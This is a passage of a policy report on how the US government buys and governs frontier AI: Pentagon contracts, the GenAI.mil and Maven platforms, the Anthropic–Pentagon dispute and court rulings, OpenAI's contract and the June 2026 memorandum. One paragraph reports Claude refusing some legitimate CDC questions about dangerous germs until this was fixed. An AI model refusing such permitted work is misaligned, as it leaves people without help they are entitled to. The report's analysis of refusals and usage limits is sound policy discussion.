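The state can also test models using classified information that companies are not allowed to see. From 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration worked with Anthropic on exercises that probed whether its models could reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025), the partners produced software that blocks worrying conversations, and Anthropic planned to share the approach with other companies. A private laboratory would have found this very hard to do alone, since it would need classified information to know which answers were dangerous. However, outsiders cannot check the results. The example also shows that secret testing requires only officials with the right knowledge and a company willing to give them access, not a crash programme or government ownership.

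Only governments can negotiate limits that bind their countries, and so far they have done little of this. The September accord that Mascellino describes is voluntary, and Trump signed it with six companies, not with another government. It may make those companies more careful, but it places no limits on China.

The United States and China have at least begun to talk. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's September steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. The talks are modest evidence against the assumption that China will act the same way whatever the United States does. A hotline would let each side warn the other when something went wrong, but it would not give either a reason to train its next model more slowly.

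## How the United States buys frontier AI

The United States should be better placed than any other government to buy frontier AI. Most of the leading companies are American, so Washington needs no foreign state's permission, and its armed forces have money and want the product. Since July 2025 the Pentagon has signed agreements with four of these companies. Its staff now use some of the best models in the world, but they got them late and with fewer features than the public has. The Pentagon has also come to depend on another company, Palantir, to make the models useful in war.

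### Agreements to build prototypes

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed two-year agreements with four companies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts*. Each was worth up to $200 million, with no commitment to spend that much.

The Pentagon described its need very broadly, asking the companies to build prototypes of tools that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" anywhere in the armed forces. A navy can specify a torpedo's range and then test whether the torpedo meets it. Such a specification is much harder to write for a general-purpose model, so the Pentagon seems to have been paying the companies partly to help it find out what it wanted.

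The evidence comes from more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that journalists obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit and reported in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Under all four agreements, the companies supply their best models, brief officials on what future models may be able to do, and comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, the Pentagon can give them test data and briefings on missions and threats, which they can use to develop new products. Company engineers and policy experts also join officials in tabletop exercises that simulate real-world crises. Google agreed to run seminars on responsible use and to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement lets the company's engineers work inside the military, including in the commands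 that run wars.

Advocates of building AI around defence want the state to shape what companies make, and these agreements give it some means of doing so without owning a laboratory. But the companies also gain influence over what the government thinks it needs. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects to a clause under which the companies forecast the risks of their own future models. She calls this a conflict of interest and wants independent assessors to make the forecasts. Her objection is fair, though the assessors would need the same early access to models that the companies have. The papers show what the parties agreed to do, but not how many briefings or exercises took place.

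OpenAI may also be adapting its models for military work. One version of its contract refers to "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security, with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon both say this was a draft and that the final contract does not contain the phrase. The agreement OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks, still has a heading about testing and refining these models, but the government redacted everything beneath it.

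### How ChatGPT reached the Pentagon's desks

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says the time needed to choose a supplier has fallen from months to less than ten days. The department now makes more use of "other transaction" agreements, which avoid most of the ordinary purchasing rules, and of an online marketplace where suppliers can compete by submitting a five-minute video.

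The long wait comes afterwards, while officials decide whether the product is safe to connect to military networks. Stanley called these approvals a bottleneck that is "really really hard to get around", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). He said the whole process, from the first public announcement to permission to operate, could still take 18 months. His office is trying AI tools to speed up the approvals.

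In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial models. Google's Gemini was the only one available at first, but officials said that OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok would soon follow. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would be added, but staff could not use it until 31 August, about 13 months after OpenAI's July 2025 agreement. Grok became available the same day. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Claude was never added because Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over limits on its use.

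A model must pass security tests involving the NSA and the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks before it can join GenAI.mil, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). ChatGPT and Grok passed at Impact Level 5, which allows them to handle sensitive but unclassified information. A logistics officer can use ChatGPT to draft a transport plan, but not to summarise a secret intelligence report. Testing may not explain the whole delay, since the department was also renegotiating its contracts with these companies during the winter.

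A frontier model can go out of date in 13 months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that the leader in AI changes every month, perhaps every week. Stanley's answer is to license software instead of owning it, so that the supplier can improve it without a new contract, but other delays remain. ChatGPT launched on GenAI.mil with basic features, and the department said it would add more over time. The June 2026 memorandum on national security AI also tells agencies to make sure that no supplier can materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule protects soldiers from sudden changes in a model's behaviour, but it probably also delays improvements.

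### Palantir's place between the model and the soldier

Pentagon officers choose what to bomb using the Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven gathers satellite images, drone video, radar signals and other data onto a single map. In 2024 US forces in the Middle East used a version that drew on 179 sources. Software draws a box around each possible target. The user picks one, compares the aircraft or weapons that could reach it by distance, time and fuel, and then orders the strike on the same screen.

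Language models, added later, let analysts question the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official quoted in a book about Project Maven credits the models with making targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from image recognition.

Palantir acts as the integrator, connecting other companies' models to the military's data and screens. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude became the first frontier model on classified networks through a 2024 deal under which Palantir and Amazon ran the secure software and cloud services that hosted it. Palantir's business customers can choose from a catalogue of models, but few were available on classified networks, and for a time the Pentagon relied on Claude alone. Michael said he could not "turn on a few other models that easily" because each one takes a great deal of work to install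 on a protected system. By spring 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to supply AI for classified networks, according to DefenseScoop. By September, newer ChatGPT and Grok models had taken over Claude's work in Maven.

Maven grew from more than 20,000 users in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026, and passed 100,000 after the war with Iran began, according to DefenseScoop's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps had limited the system to selected units on one secret network, but a licence that started on 1 October opened it to every command. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, which would give it steady funding. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes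 $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for managing battles.

Stanley says that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. These figures measure speed and are little evidence of whether the strikes hit the right targets. An American strike on the first day of the Iran war killed 120 schoolchildren. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part, he did not know.

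The Pentagon has several model suppliers but still faces vendor lock-in, which is dependence on one supplier that is slow or costly to replace. Palantir says that its software works with many models, so officials can now change the model inside Maven fairly easily. Switching from Palantir itself would be much harder, because Maven has replaced six to ten older systems and each new unit that trains on it adds to the cost of a switch. Terrill describes Maven as government-owned, but in documents that CSIS reviewed, Palantir describes it as running on the company's platform, so the government might own Maven and still be unable to run it without Palantir.

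### Twenty minutes at home, four hours at work

Pentagon staff use GenAI.mil for ordinary office work and have taken to it quickly. It had a million users after two months and 1.5 million by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). By the end of August it had 1.7 million, out of more than 3 million people entitled to use it. Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported a further jump in September, perhaps because staff wanted to try ChatGPT. Some of the growth was compulsory, since the Navy told its commands to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April.

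According to officials, nine Army writers used GenAI.mil to produce the full orders for a large exercise in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Michael said a report to Congress that needed 200 hours of staff time now takes five, according to Fortune (2026). Both claims come from people promoting the platform, and Michael did not say whether the five hours include checking the draft.

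*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) includes a very different account from another official, who asked not to be named. This official pays for Claude at home and said it takes 20 minutes to do what would take four hours on government systems. Most of the official's reasons concern what the model can connect to. GenAI.mil has no API, which would let other software use the model. The official could not use it inside an email inbox or build agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own.

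The twelvefold gap is one person's estimate, and access seems to vary. In July the Pentagon's GenAI task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that members of the task force also worked from a tent at Fort Campbell in Kentucky, where they and the Army's 101st Airborne Division built an agent that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. These cases support the official's diagnosis, because the large savings came when someone with technical skill worked beside the users to fit the model to their work, and most of the department's staff have no such help.

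Some of the restrictions have good reasons, because governments face risks that a home user with a Claude subscription does not. Garrett Lee, who sells security software to governments, describes an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans, each properly protected. If someone asked which units were likely to run into trouble in the next 60 days, the system could write an assessment of military weakness that appeared in none of the documents. An agent with access to everybody's inbox would create the same danger on a larger scale.

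Heavy use also costs money, and the Army badly underestimated its demand. In May 2026 it announced unlimited tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies meter the use of their models. By mid-June it had used up its supply and brought back limits, according to an internal email that Weisberger (2026) quotes in *U.S. Army finds out unlimited isn’t*. Weisberger puts the annual supply at 100 million tokens, which seems far too low, since Stanley has mentioned military agents using 894 million a day.

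### Civilian agencies

Civilian departments have mostly bought chatbots through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates prices for the whole federal government. In August 2025 the GSA announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each supply agencies for $1 for a year. The companies were giving up revenue to win customers, and an agency that reorganises its work around a chatbot will be in a poor position to bargain when the price goes up.

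The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 the year before. These are counts of projects, so they do not measure how many civil servants use the tools or whether the tools help them.

Low prices did not protect federal agencies from losing a supplier. In February 2026 President Trump ordered all of them to stop using Anthropic's models within six months because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, although few civilian departments were involved.

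### The June 2026 memorandum

Civil-liberties groups criticised Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, for the rules it removed. Much of the rest is meant to speed up the slow buying described above. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to change their procurement processes so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. The stated aim is to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff.

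Officials had 90 days, until 3 September, to draw up a roadmap for giving every national security agency enough computing power. The roadmap should include highly secure data centres and a test range where agencies can try out AI for national security work. Both depend on money from Congress.

Agencies are also to use special hiring and pay rules to recruit AI specialists. By 3 October, officials were to introduce a training course for staff and start setting up a reserve of outside experts the government could call on.

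The memorandum does not require agencies to publish the procurement review or the compute roadmap, so outsiders can judge them only by results. The Pentagon did well on choice of vendors, with models from three companies on GenAI.mil more than a month before the deadline. But the department had been planning this since December 2025, and it made its eight agreements for classified networks before Trump signed the memorandum. Progress on speed was less clear. Stanley was still talking about 18 months in September, and his office was going through the schedule piece by piece. On 22 September, almost three weeks after the roadmap was due, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called compute one of the department's biggest challenges and said the department was still asking Congress for money.

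The staffing evidence is discouraging, though most of it predates the memorandum. A GAO report published in October found that the Pentagon office responsible for safe and responsible AI use had filled three of its ten posts as of February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. A buyer without such staff has to rely more on the seller's claims about its product.

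### Owning the machines

Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, thinks this dependence is the central problem. In the assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, he writes that the United States buys a technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". He does not think the government can outbuild the companies that made the data centres and models, so he wants it to create leverage instead. It can offer lucrative contracts, share intelligence about threats, keep several rival suppliers, and threaten to cancel contracts. It can also develop its own tests, so that it does not have to take a company's word. Under President Biden, a civilian standards agency ran voluntary tests of frontier models. Trump's memorandum moves the testing inside the national security agencies and makes it a condition of purchase.

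Nguyen's argument for testing is stronger than his argument about money. He counts the United States among the largest customers for AI, but government contracts are a tiny share of Anthropic's revenue, so cancelling one would not hurt the company much. The government probably has more leverage through its intelligence about hackers and its classified knowledge, which the companies cannot buy elsewhere.

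Mazol said the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres and wants "sovereign data centers" that the government would own and contractors would run. The Pentagon calls this plan AI Arsenal. Some of the computers would sit in the regions where the military expects to fight, and others would travel in containers close to the front. The plan matches the administration's request for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which is more than 50 times the combined ceiling of the four July 2025 agreements. In late September the proposal was still before Congress, and Mazol said the funding was one of the department's main legislative goals.

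There is a good case for government-owned computing where no company can do the work. For example, a model trained on secret sonar recordings needs a secure place to train. The case is weaker for owning all the computing power the military uses, because Amazon already hosts models on classified networks and the government would have to keep paying to replace chips that age within a few years. Even if it owned the computing, the Pentagon would still depend on companies for its models. Stanley calls the department "a commercial-first organization" and expects it to license commercial models, adapt them with its own data and build its own tools only when it has to.

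The Energy Department's Genesis Mission goes further towards public ownership. Trump's November 2025 order directs the department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform where researchers can train and run models. The June memorandum also gives the mission a military role, directing the department to use it to develop AI for national security, partly through private companies. The Energy Department is better prepared for this than the Pentagon because it already owns the supercomputers and employs scientists who know how to use them, but the mission still relies on companies for some of its computing and models.

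## Who decides what a government may do with a model it buys

The Pentagon expects to keep licensing commercial models, so it also has to settle which uses their developers may forbid. A general-purpose model can translate a letter, help choose a target or search the records of millions of citizens, and its developer may know better than the buyer which of these it does badly. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over two such uses. The Trump administration responded by declaring the company a risk to national security, and by the autumn two courts had issued conflicting rulings on whether it could do so.

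### Two limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Most of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out facts that neither side contested. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public ones and allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or enforce them technically. The limits did not trouble officials at first, and the Pentagon cleared the company for top secret work after vetting it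 for 18 months.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted an any-lawful-use clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even one the supplier's own policy forbids. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. On 9 January 2026, in a memorandum section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put the clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

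The dispute was therefore only about lawful uses that Anthropic forbade. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. It may also be legal for an agency to have a model combine the many separate records it lawfully holds about a person.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft wording from December to early March. The emails were courteous, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. He might instead use the Defense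 Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that using Claude is a security risk and the second that the department needs it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it can bar the supplier from defence work. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S.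 Department of War*, no American company had received this designation before.

Hegseth signed the formal designations afterwards, on 3 March, under two laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received his letters, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two sides did not reach a deal.

### What each side had right

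Anthropic's case was partly technical. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake would be. Officials had good reason to listen, because the company had trained and tested the model. This argument would no longer apply once a model passed suitable tests. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", an objection that better engineering would not remove.

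Amodei argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". An official could always look up one person's address, travel and purchases, but no agency has enough officials to do this for everyone. That shortage of staff has protected Americans alongside the law, and a capable model could remove that protection. The argument does not depend on Claude making mistakes, since a model that combined the records perfectly would be more worrying. Two civil-liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, supported the company in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

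In his best argument, Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Anthropic's limits might be wise, but nobody had elected Amodei to set them, and another company might choose worse ones.

The Pentagon also had a practical worry. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to phone the company for permission for any exception needed during an operation. A commander under attack cannot wait for that permission. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions, and the call was a way to relax a limit. Still, requiring the supplier's consent for an exception gives it some power over the operation.

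Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Nobody has shown that the company tried to stop it, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, nevertheless argues that such doubts matter. Thayer writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who rely on it.

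Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, as Judge Lin said in March in a passage quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. She added that the wider policy question was not for her court to decide. An essay in Lawfare lists the ordinary methods, including cancelling contracts, declining to renew them and telling other contractors not to use Anthropic's products on particular jobs. The Pentagon replied that these would not deal with the risk Anthropic posed as a subcontractor. The concern is reasonable because Palantir and other firms had built Claude into what they sold. But Michael did not mention it when he justified the designation, and Judge Lin pointed to existing rules that cover subcontractors.

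### Why the courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in California over the 2010 law and in Washington over the 2018 law. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) stresses that these are different legal authorities. Their different wording explains much of the split.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 2010 law on the Pentagon's national security systems | 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing |
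| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Did officials punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, they acted because contract talks failed |
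| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's main fear had no basis. In a memo dated 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The installed model does not change by itself, and the department tests each new model before using it. Government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Judge Lin replied that many suppliers of defence software could do the same. She concluded that Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal.

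The department had also skipped steps that the 2010 law and its own rules required. Hegseth had to consider milder measures and tell Congress why they would not work, but he discussed none in his six identical letters to committees. The under secretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

The First Amendment ruling depended on the government's motive, and Judge Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. But Lin noted that the limits had been in place for two years, and that nobody had recorded a concern about supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo cited its hostility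 in the press. Michael's friendly email and the government's later talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model also made it hard to believe that officials really feared sabotage.

The judge set aside the designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government conceded had no basis in statute. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the department free to choose other suppliers by lawful means.

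The D.C. Circuit had shown more deference to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the 2018-law designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a financial risk to one company against interference with the supply of AI during a war, as the United States had attacked Iran within days of the dispute. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges emphasized that AI is unpredictable. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

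Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, which Rao joined, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude in the sense of the 2018 law when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but Katsas wrote that the law's definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in a passage quoted in the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A restriction can therefore count as a supply-chain risk even if the company declares it openly.

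The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without reviewing Claude's uses system by system, and that wartime urgency excused the lack of a prior hearing. On free speech, it pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's campaigning for years and had kept negotiating after the company publicly called for limits. This suggests that campaigning alone did not provoke the designation, but it does not explain why Hegseth devoted so much of his announcement to the company's attitude. He probably objected both to the refusal and to Anthropic making it public, so the legal question is whether he would have gone as far if the company had refused privately.

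Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. In her dissent, she argued that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it. Because the list begins with sabotage and malicious tampering, she reasoned, its last item should also involve deception. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government apply the designation to any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith.

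The majority has one good answer, because the same list includes extracting data, which a supplier can do without malice. Henderson's worry about scope is harder to answer. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on Katsas's reading the secretary could probably designate any of them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* suggests that he could also designate an ordinary software firm because it can cut off a customer who does not pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's commentary, raises the same question about a logistics company that will not send its staff into a war zone without protection. The 2018 law still requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary, but a court that reviews this finding as lightly as the D.C. Circuit did will rarely stop him.

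On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the panel extended a law aimed at hostile foreigners to every government contractor, and that the ruling conflicts with the court's own decisions about fair procedure. In August the same court found that the government had denied proper procedure to Hesai, a Chinese firm that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company".

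Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The administration asked the judges on 18 November to refuse it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full appeals courts seldom rehear cases, though a dissent and a conflicting ruling in California improve Anthropic's chances. The government's appeal against Judge Lin's early order is on hold at another appeals court.

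### The cost of removing Claude

Anthropic has won one case but lost another, over a designation that still keeps Claude out of Pentagon work. Contractors cannot use Claude to perform defence contracts that carry the restriction. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government.

Civilian agencies had begun removing Claude within hours of Trump's post. The personnel office blocked access the same day, and the Treasury and the State Department followed. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had worked with Anthropic to stop its models from revealing nuclear secrets, told its teams to pause work that used the company's AI. Judge Lin's first order, on 26 March, halted these measures. By April, according to news reports she cited, the NSA and NASA were deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

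The Pentagon had more to remove. On 5 March its chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until 1 September. The department missed that deadline, despite having newer ChatGPT and Grok models to switch to and an order from the top to hurry. By mid-September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Claude, and it hoped to finish by October. The war in Iran, which overlapped with the switch, made the job harder. The Pentagon did replace its only frontier model on classified networks, which modestly supports the view that competition protects the state. But even a buyer with several willing suppliers may need more than half a year to switch.

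The dispute also hurt firms that had no part in it. Trade associations told the California court that members had lost contracts, frozen partnerships and started rebuilding products. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Lawyers cannot say exactly how far the remaining ban reaches. For example, it is unclear whether a contractor's use of accounting software that runs on Claude counts as performing a defence contract. Some firms may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe, so the ban can have some of the effect of Hegseth's broader order, which a court struck down.

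Anthropic estimated that the measures, if fully enforced, would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. Its total revenue has grown greatly since then, and the D.C. Circuit cited reports that investors valued it at more than $900 billion. This growth suggests that a company with few government customers can survive a refusal that might ruin a specialised defence supplier. It does not prove that the measures were harmless, because Judge Lin's order had suspended the broadest of them.

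### OpenAI accepts the clause

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. It accepted lawful use as the general rule and negotiated limits within it. The wording OpenAI published bars the Pentagon from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would keep its own technical safeguards, or "safety layer", around the models.

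The contract's limit on weapons is weaker than it looks, because it loosens if the Pentagon relaxes its own policy on human control, unless a law or regulation still applies. Anthropic's limit would have stayed the same until the two sides renegotiated. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day he lost the customer, but he was right that such promises are hard to check.

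One advantage of technical safeguards over a contractual ban is that a model can refuse an official's request to compile a list of protesters, while a ban takes effect only if somebody discovers the violation. But safeguards also attract the objection that persuaded the D.C. Circuit, because a company that trains its model to refuse requests restricts what the government can do with it.

That is probably why refusals became a subject of negotiation, and why "minimal refusal rates" appeared in what OpenAI and the Pentagon call a draft of their contract. Agencies can have good reasons for wanting fewer refusals. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has to ask about dangerous germs to study epidemics, but in 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its questions until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Reducing refusals would also remove a check on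 officials with worse reasons for asking.

OpenAI also published principles in July 2026. A company can revise its principles without anyone else's consent, as OpenAI did when it deleted its ban on military use in January 2024. The contract therefore protects the public better than the principles do, even though outsiders can read all of the principles but only parts of the contract.

### What the June memorandum adds

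Trump's memorandum of 5 June on national security AI, NSPM-11, extended the Pentagon's demand for control to the intelligence services and other security agencies. It directs them to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. It also prohibits changing a system without the government's approval.

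If a model runs on the supplier's servers, the contract would have to bar the supplier from closing the account or replacing the model, and the agency would still rely on the supplier to comply. Claude ran as a fixed copy on the Pentagon's systems, so on the evidence before Judge Lin, Anthropic would have passed the technical part of the test.

A promise in the contract not to use the model for some purpose is a harder case. It gives the supplier no technical way to block that use, but the supplier could sue if the government broke the promise, and officials might see that as a capability to "prevent use". Trump did not include the any-lawful-use clause in the memorandum, so agencies outside the Pentagon could interpret the memorandum either way.

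The memorandum also requires agency heads, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. The rule covers subcontractors, which closes the gap the Pentagon complained of in court. An agency that cannot manage without such a company may grant a waiver of up to one year, and its head must report the waiver to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

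The law firm Crowell & Moring expects officials to turn these policies into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). That would help suppliers, because Trump did not define a "pattern of conduct". A company that had refused one clause in several negotiations could not tell whether it had shown such a pattern or only bargained hard. The agency that wants the clause also judges the conduct, so a cautious supplier will tend to accept the clause before anyone invokes the rule.

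The policies that suppliers must respect include some limits on the government. Agencies may not use AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech, and agency heads are accountable for this. In principle, the termination rule could therefore apply to a company that helped an agency spy illegally, but that same agency would have to enforce it. The memorandum also gives private citizens no right to sue over a breach, so people under surveillance would have to rely on other laws.

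### Rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last rewritten in 2023. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, and it does not require a person to approve each shot. A weapon could therefore comply with the directive and still break Anthropic's limit.

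In the June memorandum Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and told him to review it every year. The revision has to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring thought the revision might radically change the American approach to AI in war. Annual review makes sense for a policy about technology that changes every few months, but it also gives the secretary, whose forces would use the weapons, a yearly opportunity to loosen the rules. Contracts that refer to department policy, as OpenAI's does, would change without new negotiation.

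Congress has drafted its own rules on autonomous weapons for the fiscal 2027 defence bill, the annual law that authorises military programmes. A rule in that bill would be harder to remove than one in a directive, because a secretary could not rewrite it alone. The contract clause that caused the dispute lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, so under such contracts a new statute would limit its use of every supplier's model at once. Companies would not have to insist on the rule and could not win business by waiving it.

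Drafts can change, and provisions often disappear, when the House and the Senate negotiate a common text from their separate versions. The wording also matters. A requirement for "human involvement" would achieve little if an officer could satisfy it by approving 200 targets a minute, but requiring a person to approve every shot might make it impossible to defend a ship against a swarm of drones. A workable law would probably set different rules for defence against incoming weapons and for attacks on people, and would specify who may grant exceptions and how soon Congress must be told of them.

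The dispute is about domestic surveillance as well as autonomous weapons. Amodei complains that the law has fallen behind the technology. The law on domestic surveillance that Nguyen calls for in his assessment with Horowitz would address that complaint more directly than any contract could.

### Who should hold the decision

Suppose an agency wants to use a model to search lawfully purchased location records for everyone who attended a demonstration, to see whether any of them has links to a foreign power. The agency's lawyers think this is legal, but the company that supplies the model thinks it is wrong.

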